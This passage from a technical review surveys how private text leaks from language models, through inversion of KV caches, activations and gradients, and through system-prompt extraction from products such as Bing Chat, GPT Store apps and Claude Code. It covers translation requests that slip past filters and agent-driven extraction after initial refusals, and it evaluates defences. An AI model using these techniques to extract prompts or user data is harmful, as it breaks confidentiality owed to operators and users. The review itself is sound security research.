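A learned inverter was less affected by the change. One trained on Llama-3.1 and applied to Llama-3 without further training had a token F1 of 79 on mental-health prompts, but only 41 on programming prompts. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives some protection against a search that uses the public weights, but little against an auditor who can train an inverter on the fine-tuned model.

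### Key-value caches

A model caches two vectors per token at each layer, the key and the value, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token. Attention uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter and the values to draw information from them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, explain that these caches can fill gigabytes, so services usually store and move them unencrypted to keep responses fast. Even services that run the model in protected hardware may keep the cache outside it, where the cloud provider can read it. The researchers assume an attacker who has the cache and the weights of either the model or the public model it was derived from. They test three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

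The simplest attack uses algebra. Apart from a known rotation that encodes position, the key is

k = x W

where *x* is the input to the attention layer and W is a weight matrix. If W is square and has an inverse, the attacker can compute x = k W⁻¹. At the first layer, *x* comes directly from a token's embedding and reveals the token. This recovered the text almost perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-7B, but it failed at deeper layers, where *x* already mixes information from several tokens. Most newer models use shorter keys and values, so W is no longer square and many inputs give the same key. On Llama-3.1-8B the attack recovered nothing.

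The second attack resembles SipIt, except that the attacker compares cache entries instead of activations. The attacker sorts the vocabulary by the probability the model assigns to each token, tests 256 candidates at a time, and stops when one fits far better than the others in its group. The attack needs only one layer, which can be any layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, testing only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the time per prompt from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds and kept 96% of the quality.

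A small error rate in the stopping rule compounds over a prompt. In the first version, a wrong token passed by chance 0.13% of the time. If the right token is the 64th tried, the chance of rejecting all 63 wrong ones before it is about 92%. For a prompt of 20 such tokens, the chance of no false match is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. An attacker who can submit known texts and observe the resulting caches can set a better threshold. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for this improved attack, on a scale of 0 to 100.

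| Target | Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 12 | 48 |
| Llama-2 7B | LLaMA-7B | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning mattered least at the first layer, perhaps because the differences between the two models had not yet built up. Weights from a separately trained model were useless, even though it came from the same company.

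In the third attack, the attacker loads the whole stolen cache into the model and gets the model to restate the cache's contents. The average ROUGE-L was 42, but this attack needs only one reply and doesn't require an exact numerical match. Luo and colleagues expect it to work even when a service has deleted part of the cache to save memory, which would defeat the second attack.

### Activations exchanged during training

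Petals can also fine-tune models across several servers. The activations passed between servers then come from private training text, so an attacker who inverts them recovers training data that the model may never memorise. Like a gradient attack, this recovers training text, but large batches don't prevent it because each text's activations stay separate.

Training also makes the attack harder because the weights change at every step. A peer may know the original public model but not the current weights of the layers that other peers run. The experiments on fine-tuned targets suggest that the attack would work best early in training and close to the first layer. LoRA and similar methods keep much of the model fixed, but Dong and colleagues' results show that even small changes can spoil a search.

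These experiments all attacked models that were answering prompts, so they are indirect evidence about training. Fan and Wang cite earlier attacks on split training that used learned inverters, forged gradients or both. An honest-but-curious peer can use only a learned inverter, which it would need to train on pairs of texts and activations from the current model, or from a copy similar enough for the inverter to transfer.

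### Rounding and random noise

Dong and colleagues evaluated defences on Llama-3-8B with mental-health prompts. Even the weakest differential-privacy noise they tried defeated Token Basis Selection, so they tested the defences against their learned inverter. They measured the model's quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Recovery | MMLU |
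|---|---|---|
| None | Token F1 88.8, similarity 97 | 65% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | Token F1 88.8, similarity 97 | 65% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Token F1 88.6, similarity 97 | 62% |
| Dropout of at least 70% of activation entries | Similarity above 70 | About 25% |
| Noise on embeddings, σ = 0.01 | Almost unchanged | Below 40% |
| Noise on embeddings, σ = 0.05 or more | Attack fails | About 25% |
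| Differential privacy, ε = 5,000 | Almost unchanged | Slightly lower |

The rounding results concern the model's weights, not the transmitted activations that von Strauss rounded.

With dropout, the attacker may have recovered fewer than half the tokens, even at a cosine similarity just above 70. In the tests on fine-tuned targets, a similarity of 72 went with a token F1 of 43. Dropout is still a poor defence, since the model was already useless by that point.

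An ε of 5,000 gives no meaningful guarantee. The researchers also calculated the noise from the range of a single activation entry, but a guarantee for a whole prompt would have to cover thousands of entries for each token and need far more noise. As with the gradient attacks, success against such light noise isn't evidence that stronger differential privacy would fail.

Fan and Wang added noise directly to the activations that the client sends and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers from 0 to 4. They also tried sparsification, in which the client sets the smallest entries to zero. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions, including those for PriPert, their own defence.

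| Defence | Token precision | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 | 99% | 3.1 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Noise of 1 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Smallest 50% of entries set to zero | 93% | 2.4 |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 28% | 1.6 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 37% | 2.9 |
| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 3% | 2.3 |

Random noise stopped the attack only when it also ruined the answers. On Falcon3-1B, even noise that ruined the answers didn't stop the attack. A noise level of 1 lowered answer quality to 0.5, but ActInv still had a precision of 79%.

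Running more layers on the client protects the text somewhat. With half the entries set to zero, ActInv's precision on Qwen3-0.6B fell from nearly 100% after two layers to 93% after five and 78% after seven. But a client that ran seven layers would need more memory and computing power, which split inference is supposed to save.

### Choosing which entries to remove

PriPert uses the fact that some changes to an activation disturb an attacker's reconstruction much more than others of the same size. The client estimates how strongly each entry affects the recovered input and uses these estimates to choose which entries to set to zero. On Qwen3-30B, removing half the entries this way lowered the attacker's precision to 48%, compared with 97% for ordinary sparsification, and gave better answers. PriPert did less well on Falcon3-1B, where removing half the entries left precision at 59% and lowered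 answer quality to 1.2.

PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with 1.0 second for the simpler defences. It would be slower on a phone.

PriPert may also protect less against an attacker who adapts to it. ActInv adapts only partly, although Fan and Wang argue that it already does so because cosine distance ignores zero entries. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the client sets the second entry to zero, so the attacker sees (3, 0). The true input's activation has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with (3, 0), while a wrong input whose activation is (3, 0) has a similarity of 1, so the search favours the wrong input. An attacker could correct this by setting the same entries of every trial activation to zero before comparing. Feng and colleagues' attack on pruned gradients worked only with the equivalent change. Until someone tests PriPert against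 an attacker who makes this correction, its scores are best read as results against one who doesn't know about the defence.

### Obfuscated caches and confidential inference

Other defences transform the data reversibly, so that the model's answers don't suffer. KV-Cloak, which Luo and colleagues propose for caches, stores a block of keys K as

K′ = S P K M

where S and M are secret invertible matrices and P is a random reordering of the tokens in the block. The service can undo S and M when it needs the keys. It doesn't have to undo P, because attention adds up contributions from all the tokens, and each key already contains its position. P is new for every block. Without it, an attacker could submit carefully chosen prompts, compare the stored results and solve for S and M.

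Luo and colleagues report that KV-Cloak reduced the results of all three of their attacks to the level of random noise, with almost no loss of accuracy and usually less than 1% added delay. It protects against someone who can read the stored cache, but not against someone who can read the running model's memory, where the keys appear in usable form.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that tries to hide the prompt from the cloud provider running the model. Talaria uses a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose memory the provider can't read, for the steps that don't need the model's weights, including computing attention scores and choosing each token. The provider's ordinary processors do the large multiplications by the weights, but they receive only disguised activations.

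To multiply an activation E by a weight matrix W, the virtual machine adds a random mask M to E, sends E + M to the provider, and receives (E + M)W. It then subtracts MW to get EW. The virtual machine doesn't have W, so it builds each mask from a few public rows that the provider has already multiplied by W. Suppose the public row is (1, 1, 0) and W is a single column with entries 1, 2 and 1. The provider computes their product, 3, once. To hide the activation (2, 5, 7), the virtual machine picks the secret number 10, adds 10 times the public row, and sends (12, 15, 7). The provider returns 12 + 30 + 7 = 49. The virtual machine subtracts 10 × 3 to get 19, which equals EW.

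Huang and colleagues report that Talaria reduced token reconstruction from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average, with output identical to the original model's. The small example also shows a possible weakness. Because the provider knows the public row, it knows that the mask changed the first two entries equally and left the third unchanged. It can therefore work out that the third entry is 7 and that the first two differ by 3.

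The same problem arises at full size if the masks combine fewer public rows than the activation has entries. This limit protects the weights, because a client with as many independent rows as entries could solve for W. But it also leaves some directions of the activation unmasked, and an attacker could run a search like SipIt on those directions alone. The privacy proof doesn't rule out this attack because it assumes a mask that covers every direction.

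## Experiments that compare signals on the same text

Most of the experiments so far used different texts and models, so their scores are weak evidence of which signal leaks more. The choice of text alone can change a result greatly. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) ran one simple attack on activations from the sixth layer of GPT-2. It recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of tokens in program code and 63% in Wikipedia text.

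A fair comparison tests every signal on the same texts and the same model. No published experiment seems to do this for outputs, activations and gradients together. One study compares outputs with activations, and a few measure what gradients add to activations.

### Outputs against activations

Dong and colleagues compared their activation attacks with two inverters that use outputs. Logit2text uses the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and output2prompt uses sampled replies. They found 479 prompts that appear in both inverters' test sets, all from Instructions-2M and none longer than 63 tokens. The target model was Llama-2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers.

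| Signal | Attack | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Logit2text | 25.40% | 75.22 |
| Text replies | Output2prompt | 16.21% | 75.94 |
| Activations, layer 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.61% | 88.22 |
| Activations, layer 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.05% | 87.86 |
| Activations, layer 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.23% | 82.61 |
| Activations, layer 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.73% | 69.13 |
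| Activations, layer 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.35% | 75.32 |
| Activations, layer 32 | Token Basis Selection | 3.97% | 55.97 |

With 479 prompts, most of the exact-match rates have a standard error of about two percentage points. The best attacks on layers 2 and 8 clearly outperform both output inverters. At layer 24, the small lead over logit2text could be due to chance, and at layer 16, the token F1 is lower than for either output inverter.

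An attacker who has the last layer's activations and the weights could compute the next-token probabilities, pass them to logit2text, and recover about 25% of the prompts instead of 4%. So the bottom row doesn't mean that these activations reveal less than ordinary replies do.

The argument is less direct for whole replies, because their later tokens also depend on activations from earlier layers. But the injectivity theorem implies that the last layer almost surely determines the prompt in exact arithmetic, and attacks that test one token at a time have recovered short prompts almost perfectly from the last layer of GPT-2. The 4% score therefore reflects the weakness of Token Basis Selection at that depth, not how much information the activations contain.

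Two attacks on the same layer 8 activations recovered 6% and 48% of the prompts exactly, which supports this reading. Dong and colleagues also used a larger step size at the deeper layers to save time, though a smaller step size did not help at layer 16.

The attackers' knowledge also differed. The activation attacks used the model's weights but no example prompts. The output inverters did not use the weights, but they were trained on other prompts from Instructions-2M, which gave them an advantage on this test.

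Results from two separate studies are better matched in this respect. Dong and colleagues' learned inverter recovered 61% of held-out Instructions-2M prompts exactly from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while PILS recovered 33% from the same model's output probabilities. Both inverters were versions of T5-base, and the activation inverter was trained far less. The test samples differed, but the gap suggests that activations are considerably easier to invert than outputs when both attackers can train on similar prompts.

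### Activations with and without gradients

In split training, a server that receives activations also handles gradients. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much these gradients help an attacker. They split GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after the sixth of its 12 layers. The client runs the first six layers and sends the server one activation per token, and the server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation.

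Here, each token has its own gradient vector, whereas federated learning uses gradients with respect to the weights, summed over all the tokens in a batch. The results therefore don't show how much more text a federated server could recover if it also saw activations.

The attacker watches the traffic but has neither the server's layers nor the training labels. The attacker uses the publicly released GPT-2 weights in place of the client's fine-tuned layers. The targets were 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, none of which the client had used for fine-tuning. Politis and Pappas attacked ten fine-tuned models twice each, which gave 5,120 reconstructions per setting.

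The attacker first runs 32 public passages through the first six layers and fits a linear map from activations back to token embeddings. For each position in the private text, the attacker applies this map to the observed activation and lists the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings. The attacker then builds the text from left to right with a beam search. At each position, the attacker extends the two best partial texts with every candidate, recomputes the activations, and keeps the two extended texts whose activations best match the observed ones.

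An attacker who also sees the gradients keeps 16 of these candidates and takes the other 16 from the gradient at the previous position. That gradient contains a trace of the next token because the model's loss depends on how well it predicted it. Let *h* be the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix, wᵢ the row of that matrix for token i, and pᵢ the token's predicted probability. The gradient with respect to *h* is then

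Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ − w_next

where w_next is the row for the token that actually came next. The negative of the gradient is this row minus the average row, weighted by probability. Suppose there are three tokens with rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The average row is (1/4, 0). If B comes next, the negative gradient is (−1/4, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with B, −0.24 with A and −0.51 with C, so the attacker would list B first.

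GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its outputs, so the attacker can compare gradients with embeddings directly. The trace fades as the gradient passes back through the layers. The attacker recovered 49.98% of tokens from the gradients alone when the model was split after layer 6, but only 24% when it was split after layer 3.

The table compares the attacks with and without gradients. "Public" means that the attacker had the released weights, and "fine-tuned" means that they had the client's own weights.

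| Split after layer | Weights | Tokens, activations only | Exact texts, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact texts, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39% | 43.13% | 98.29% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81% | 51.41% | 98.72% | 66.13% |
| 6 | Public | 94.20% | 13.71% | 97.38% | 37.77% |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81% | 20.23% | 98.27% | 58.55% |

In the main test, with public weights and a split after layer 6, the gradients raised token recovery by 3.17 percentage points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64).

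Politis and Pappas checked that this gain came from the content of the gradients rather than the change to the candidate lists. When they gave the attacker the gradient of a different passage, token recovery was 93.91%. With random tokens in place of the gradient's suggestions, it was 93.89%. Both are slightly below the result without gradients, because half of each list went to poor candidates. When they gave the attacker the real gradient with noise as large as the gradient itself, token recovery was still 96.83%.

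Part of the gain from gradients makes up for the limits of the activation attack. SipIt, which also uses only activations, recovered 98.14% of tokens with the fine-tuned weights, almost as many as the attack with gradients (98.27%). A better search can therefore replace most of what gradients add when the attacker has the right weights. With the older public weights, SipIt recovered 95.25%, about two points less than the attack with gradients.

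### Small gains per token, large gains per text

Adding gradients raised token recovery by only three percentage points but nearly tripled the share of exact copies, in which all 32 tokens are correct. In the main test, reconstructions averaged 1.9 wrong tokens without gradients and 0.8 with them. Many reconstructions made without gradients had only one or two errors, so removing an error often produced an exact copy.

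The first token needs separate treatment, because no earlier gradient can suggest it. Both attacks got it wrong in almost half of the texts. For the other 31 positions, the published counts imply that accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.8%. If errors were independent, the shares of exact texts would be

without gradients: 0.53 × 0.955³¹ ≈ 13%

with gradients: 0.54 × 0.988³¹ ≈ 37%

These estimates are close to the measured 13.71% and 37.77%. Among texts with a correct first token, exact recovery rose from 26% to 70%.

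About a third of the first-token errors were only a missing or extra space before the word, so the share of texts that look perfect in print is higher than the exact-match rate. An attacker could probably correct many of the other first-token errors by trying each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens in that position.

The size of the effect depends on text length. If accuracy per token stayed the same, about 12% of 128-token texts would be recovered exactly with gradients and 0.2% without them. This is only a projection, because the experiment did not include texts longer than 32 tokens or a larger model.

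Exact-match rates also magnify other small differences. One defence in the study, designed to protect against faulty servers rather than eavesdroppers, changed token recovery by less than a point but exact recovery by up to 7.7 points.

### Larger models and noisy activations

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) had earlier combined activations and gradients, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. In its setup, the client kept both ends of the model so that the server never received the labels. For Llama-2 7B Chat, the client ran the first six layers and the last five. The honest-but-curious server received the activations after layer 6 and the gradients the client sent back at layer 27. It had the client's layers only as they were before fine-tuning.

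The BiSR attack first uses a learned inverter to estimate the text from the activations. The attacker then refines the estimate by matching the gradients, the activations, or both in turn. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-2.

| Text | Inverter alone | Gradients matched | Activations matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Everyday physics questions | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
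| Maths word problems | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Wikipedia | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The inverter was trained on news articles, so it did worst on code, and matching helped most there. Once the attacker matched the activations, adding the gradients raised the ROUGE-L score by 0.4 to 5.7 points on Llama-2 and by at most one point on GPT-2 Large and ChatGLM3-6B. This agrees with the small gain per token on GPT-2. ROUGE-L gives credit for partial matches, so the number of exact copies could have risen by more than the ROUGE-L score did.

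Gradients mattered much more when the client added noise to its activations. At the weakest noise level in one test on the physics questions, an inverter trained to cope with noise scored 55, and matching the gradients raised this to 76. Matching the noisy activations as well lowered the score to 68. At the strongest level, the three scores were 27, 56 and 48, but that much noise also badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity from 32 to 269.

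The client in this test added noise to the activations but not to the gradients, so the attacker could use the gradients to make up for what the activations had lost. The noise was also far too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, with ε between 8,000 and 14,000.

An attack that uses both activations and gradients doesn't always recover more text than one that uses a single signal. Politis and Pappas adapted BiSR to their GPT-2 split after layer 6 and gave it both signals. With the public weights, it recovered 93.2% of tokens, slightly fewer than their own attack recovered from activations alone. With the fine-tuned weights, it recovered 98.3%, matching their own attack on both signals. These results don't establish a general ranking, because the attacks had different computing budgets and BiSR was designed for a model cut in two places.

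*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested defences against several attacks on the same private texts. Existing defences could lower the score of an attack that only decoded the activations, but TAG, LAMP and BiSR, which also use gradients, remained strong in most settings. PrivPair, the paper's own defence, kept the scores of all these attacks except BiSR near zero. A developer who tests a defence only against activation attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how well it protects the text.

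### A privacy check that left out the gradients

*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a working system whose developers made this mistake. The system split the training of Qwen3-0.6B between a trusted machine and a cloud server. To hide the text, the trusted machine compressed each activation to 64 numbers, transformed it with a secret key, added noise and mixed in decoys. Each message had 32 real rows and 48 decoy rows.

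The trusted machine computed the loss from the real rows only, so each decoy's gradient was exactly zero. When the trusted machine returned the gradients, the server could pick out the real rows by discarding those with zero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 messages in each of nine runs. The original privacy check had passed because it examined only the activations.

The leak revealed which rows were real but did not reveal the text. In these runs, always guessing the most common token was right 5% to 6% of the time, and an attack on the content recovered only about one more token per hundred than that. The system's other protections therefore kept nearly all the text from the attacks that Politis and Pappas tried, which did not include any that combine messages from many training steps.

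The configuration in the nine runs lowered the model's quality too much for practical use, so Politis and Pappas repeated the test with a usable one. In all six of these runs, on two datasets, the system passed the check on activations but failed the same check when the attacker also had the gradients. Clipping each row's gradient and adding noise hid the decoys in every message they tested and raised the model's perplexity by about 1%.

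### Secret mixup

The later GPT-2 study by Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, a defence that blends a decoy into every activation instead of sending decoys as separate rows. The client sends

0.75 × true activation + 0.25 × decoy

where the decoy is a real activation from earlier training data. The client then corrects the returned gradient for the decoy's influence. Every row contains some real text, so there are no decoy rows with zero gradients to discard.

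Secret mixup prevents almost all exact recovery, but attacks still recover most tokens. With the split after layer 6 and public weights, mixup reduced the activation attack's exact recovery from 13.71% to 0.04%, but its token recovery only from 94.2% to 86.4%. At 86.4%, a 32-token text has four or five errors, enough to prevent almost every exact copy. Across all the attacks and settings with mixup, exact recovery was at most 1.48% and token recovery was between 83% and 91%.

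Secret mixup protected names better than numbers. Attackers recovered 48% to 66% of names in full, compared with 67% to 97% without the defence, but they recovered 94% to 97% of numbers. The defence also raised the model's perplexity by 27% to 32%. All the attacks on it used only activations, and none took the mixing into account, so an attacker who adapted to the defence could recover more.

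## System prompts recovered from commercial products

A chatbot's customers see neither activations nor gradients, but they can choose what to type. This is often enough to obtain the system prompt.

A typical application runs the model on the system prompt and the user's message as one text, so the model can repeat or paraphrase the prompt just as it can quote an article the user pastes in. Many models have special markers between the prompt and the user's text, which help the model tell the two apart but don't stop it from copying the prompt. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, note that the only way to guarantee secrecy is to withhold the prompt from the model, which would leave the prompt with no effect.

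The simplest attack is to ask for the system prompt. If the model refuses or a filter removes the answer, the attacker can ask for the prompt in another form, such as a translation, or give the model a reason to share it. Some attackers spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. Others compute an input string that makes an open model leak its prompt, then try the same string on a commercial product. An attacker can also train an inverter, a model that reconstructs the prompt from ordinary replies, and never ask for the prompt at all.

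### From known prompts to live products

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, an early systematic study, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested 11 models with 853 prompts whose text they knew. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 variations of a direct request to reveal it. They counted the attacker's guess as an exact success if it contained every sentence of the prompt, and as an approximate success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, regardless of any extra text.

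Averaged over three sets of prompts, the share that the researchers recovered approximately ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for Llama-2 Chat 70B. From GPT-4, they recovered 86% of prompts approximately and 63% exactly. None of these models had any added defence.

The team then tried Bing Chat, Bard, ChatGPT and Claude 3, and obtained consistent prompts from all four by asking for translations. Bing Chat's instructions included a rule against discussing them. A request in English failed, but the same request for a Japanese version worked, probably because a filter matched the English text.

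In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured prompt leaks from 1,200 live apps, 200 on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They counted 1,064 apps (89%) as leaking, with rates from 81% to 93.5% by platform. An app counted as leaking if it revealed its prompt's content, even if the wording didn't match exactly.

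About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions against disclosure. This share alone doesn't show how well such instructions work, because some of the 136 apps that didn't leak may have had them too. But even if all 136 did, about 80% of the apps with such instructions still leaked.

### A coding agent as the attacker

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for a way to extract system prompts. Its system, JustAsk, is a coding agent with 28 hand-written strategies, half for single messages and half for longer conversations. It favours strategies that have worked on the current target and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

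The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code disclosed its own system prompt on request. The specialised subagents it controls refused at first, but disclosed theirs after Claude Code tried other ways of asking. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues then ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models and reported 100% success. For these models, they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The success rate falls to 73% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 46% at 0.85. By their own grading, only Grok gave verbatim text, while 29% of the models gave detailed rules and 68% gave only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

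Some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to extract, because the researchers accessed them through an API service, where customers normally supply their own system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page, for example, states that updates to the prompts in its Claude apps do not apply to the API. A model can describe the behaviour it learned in training even without a system prompt.

Tests with a known prompt are better evidence. Two of the products JustAsk attacked, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code that contains their prompts. The recovered text had a similarity to the real prompt of 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. Another test compared JustAsk with Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of attacks, using a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts per target. JustAsk scored higher on GPT-4o (0.73 to 0.70), Raccoon scored much higher on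 DeepSeek V3 (0.95 to 0.75) and Gemini Flash, and the two were level on Claude Sonnet 4. Adapting the attack to the target therefore helped mainly when the target was hard to attack.

### Longer prompts and hidden output

Modern system prompts often define tools, procedures and output formats as well as a role. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects extraction. The study used GPT-4o with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to real product prompts of more than 4,000. An existing attack did worse on all five similarity measures as complexity increased. Its scores fell again when the attacker could see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning and tool calls.

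The experiment can't separate the effect of length from other possible causes. The higher levels also added tools, multi-step logic and defences, and the longest prompts came from a different source.

The team's own attack, ExtraHerO, recovers a prompt section by section. It first uses a template of what system prompts usually contain to obtain a rough draft. For each section, one model compares the target's replies with the draft to find gaps, and another writes the next query. The attack stops when replies add little new text, and restarts if the draft keeps growing in a way that suggests the text is made up.

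The next table gives average scores on the 150 prompts. The last column is the share of the original prompt's key terms, such as tool names and rules, that appear in the recovered text.

| Attack | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Key terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.3 | 49.8 | 16.5% |
| Output2prompt (inverter) | 0.2 | 41.0 | 0.3% |
| ExtraHerO | 5.0 | 75.1 | 30.9% |

ExtraHerO captures more of a prompt's content than the direct request does, but less of its wording. The direct request's BLEU scores varied greatly between prompts, perhaps because it sometimes returned nearly the whole text but usually returned nothing useful.

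Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer. The attacker's message appeared as text on a web page, and the attacker saw only what the agent typed in response. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, while the other attacks mostly recovered none. The 4% came from SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. The attack returned only a compact version of those descriptions.

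A patient attacker may still be able to recover a long prompt. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, used a leaked Claude prompt of 252,127 characters, or about 60,000 tokens at a typical four characters per token.

### Checking an extraction without the original

Outsiders rarely have a commercial product's real prompt to compare with what they extract, so they check whether repeated extractions agree. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a model to estimate from this agreement whether an extraction was correct. In tests with known prompts, at least 90% of the estimator's confident judgements were right for every language model tested except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%. Agreement is useful evidence when the exact wording matches, because a model is unlikely to produce the same long, made-up text repeatedly.

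Agreement in meaning is weaker evidence, as JustAsk's results show. Eleven of its 41 targets named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one under any strategy. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named DeepSeek as its developer under three strategies, OpenAI under another and StepFun under a fifth. JustAsk counted it as a success because its average consistency was 0.77. A model can learn such false but stable statements from other models' output in its training data.

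Zheng and colleagues found that in longer conversations, the consistency of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with their similarity to the real prompt. This supports their method when a prompt exists, but a model without one could still give consistent answers.

Jiang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B without a system prompt and compared the results with 79 real GPT Store prompts that the model had never received. Cosine similarity was 73 out of 100 for replies to extraction requests and 83 for texts that output2prompt reconstructed from ordinary replies. A high similarity score therefore clearly doesn't require a leak, although these figures can't be applied directly to the threshold Zheng and colleagues set, because they used a different encoder.

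For the live apps, Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaked text. For the other apps, they accepted text only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten repetitions of one query and two researchers agreed that it was a leak. Repeating a query guards against text the model invents at random, but not against text that the query itself tends to make the model invent.

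Researchers can also check a recovered prompt against collections of leaked prompts, but the entries may come from a different model or version. *Hidden in Memory* based its prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly on text extracted from Claude Opus 4.6, and checked its Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt against one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two collections may also have copied the same mistake. These problems matter less in Li and colleagues' chatbot test, because they installed the leaked prompts in GPT-4o themselves and knew exactly what the attacker should recover.

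Published prompts are more reliable but can be out of date or incomplete. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito compared their Claude 3 Sonnet extraction with a version Anthropic had made public nine days earlier, and found that the extraction lacked three sentences and had one new one. Extractions in several languages agreed, so they thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in between. Anthropic now publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, which is used in some chats without web search. A mismatch with the published prompt could therefore mean that the extraction failed or that it recovered a different version.

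When software runs on the user's computer, researchers can check a recovered prompt against the program's code. Zheng and colleagues compared a Claude Code subagent's prompt with text recovered from the installed program and found a similarity of 0.94. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that on March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in an update that exposed the program's source. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* reports that the code contained system prompt text, which gives researchers a reference for that version.

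Scores can be misleading even when the reference is correct. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original instruction is to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version telling the agent to refuse each of these steps has a ROUGE-L of 84, while a correct summary of the instruction in a different format has only 27. Their key-term score doesn't penalise invented content. For a warehouse assistant, ExtraHerO scored 100% by recovering all the key terms, but it also added duties, such as quality control and regulatory compliance, that were not in the original.

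### Instructions, filters and learned prompts

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on four leading models, a short instruction reduced the average similarity between extracted and original prompts from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long one describing the known attacks reduced it to 0.59. With Claude Opus 4.5, the short instruction slightly increased similarity. In Li and colleagues' tests, an instruction cut ExtraHerO's recovery of key terms from 50% to 15%, but cosine similarity fell only from 81 to 73, so similarity alone may understate how much an instruction protects the prompt.

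*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) reports that refusals often fail when an attacker disguises extraction as a formatting task, but that small changes to the system prompt's wording can make extraction harder.

To explain why defensive instructions fail, Yang and colleagues measured attention in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In successful attacks, the reply's first token drew more on the attacker's message and less on the defensive instruction than it did in failed attacks. They developed AREA, which adds trained vectors after the instruction to direct more attention to it. They report that AREA resists leaks about as well as the strongest existing defences, with over 33% better usability. This doesn't prove that attention was the cause, because the training also teaches the model to refuse extraction attempts.

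Filters that inspect the output work well against careless attackers. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito blocked any reply that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and the success rate of their original attack fell to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one version of Vicuna. When they asked for the text in a disguised form that they could reverse, they again recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2 70B Chat. The disguise almost never worked on Alpaca-7B, which couldn't follow the instructions well enough. *PSM* (2025) notes that paraphrases and translations also defeat these filters.

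PromptKeeper replaces word matching with a statistical test. The provider knows the prompt and the model's probabilities, so it can compute the average log-probability M of the tokens in a reply. Beforehand, it estimates how common each value of M is among replies generated with the prompt, and among replies generated without it to unrelated questions. It then computes

Λ = f_with(M) / f_without(M)

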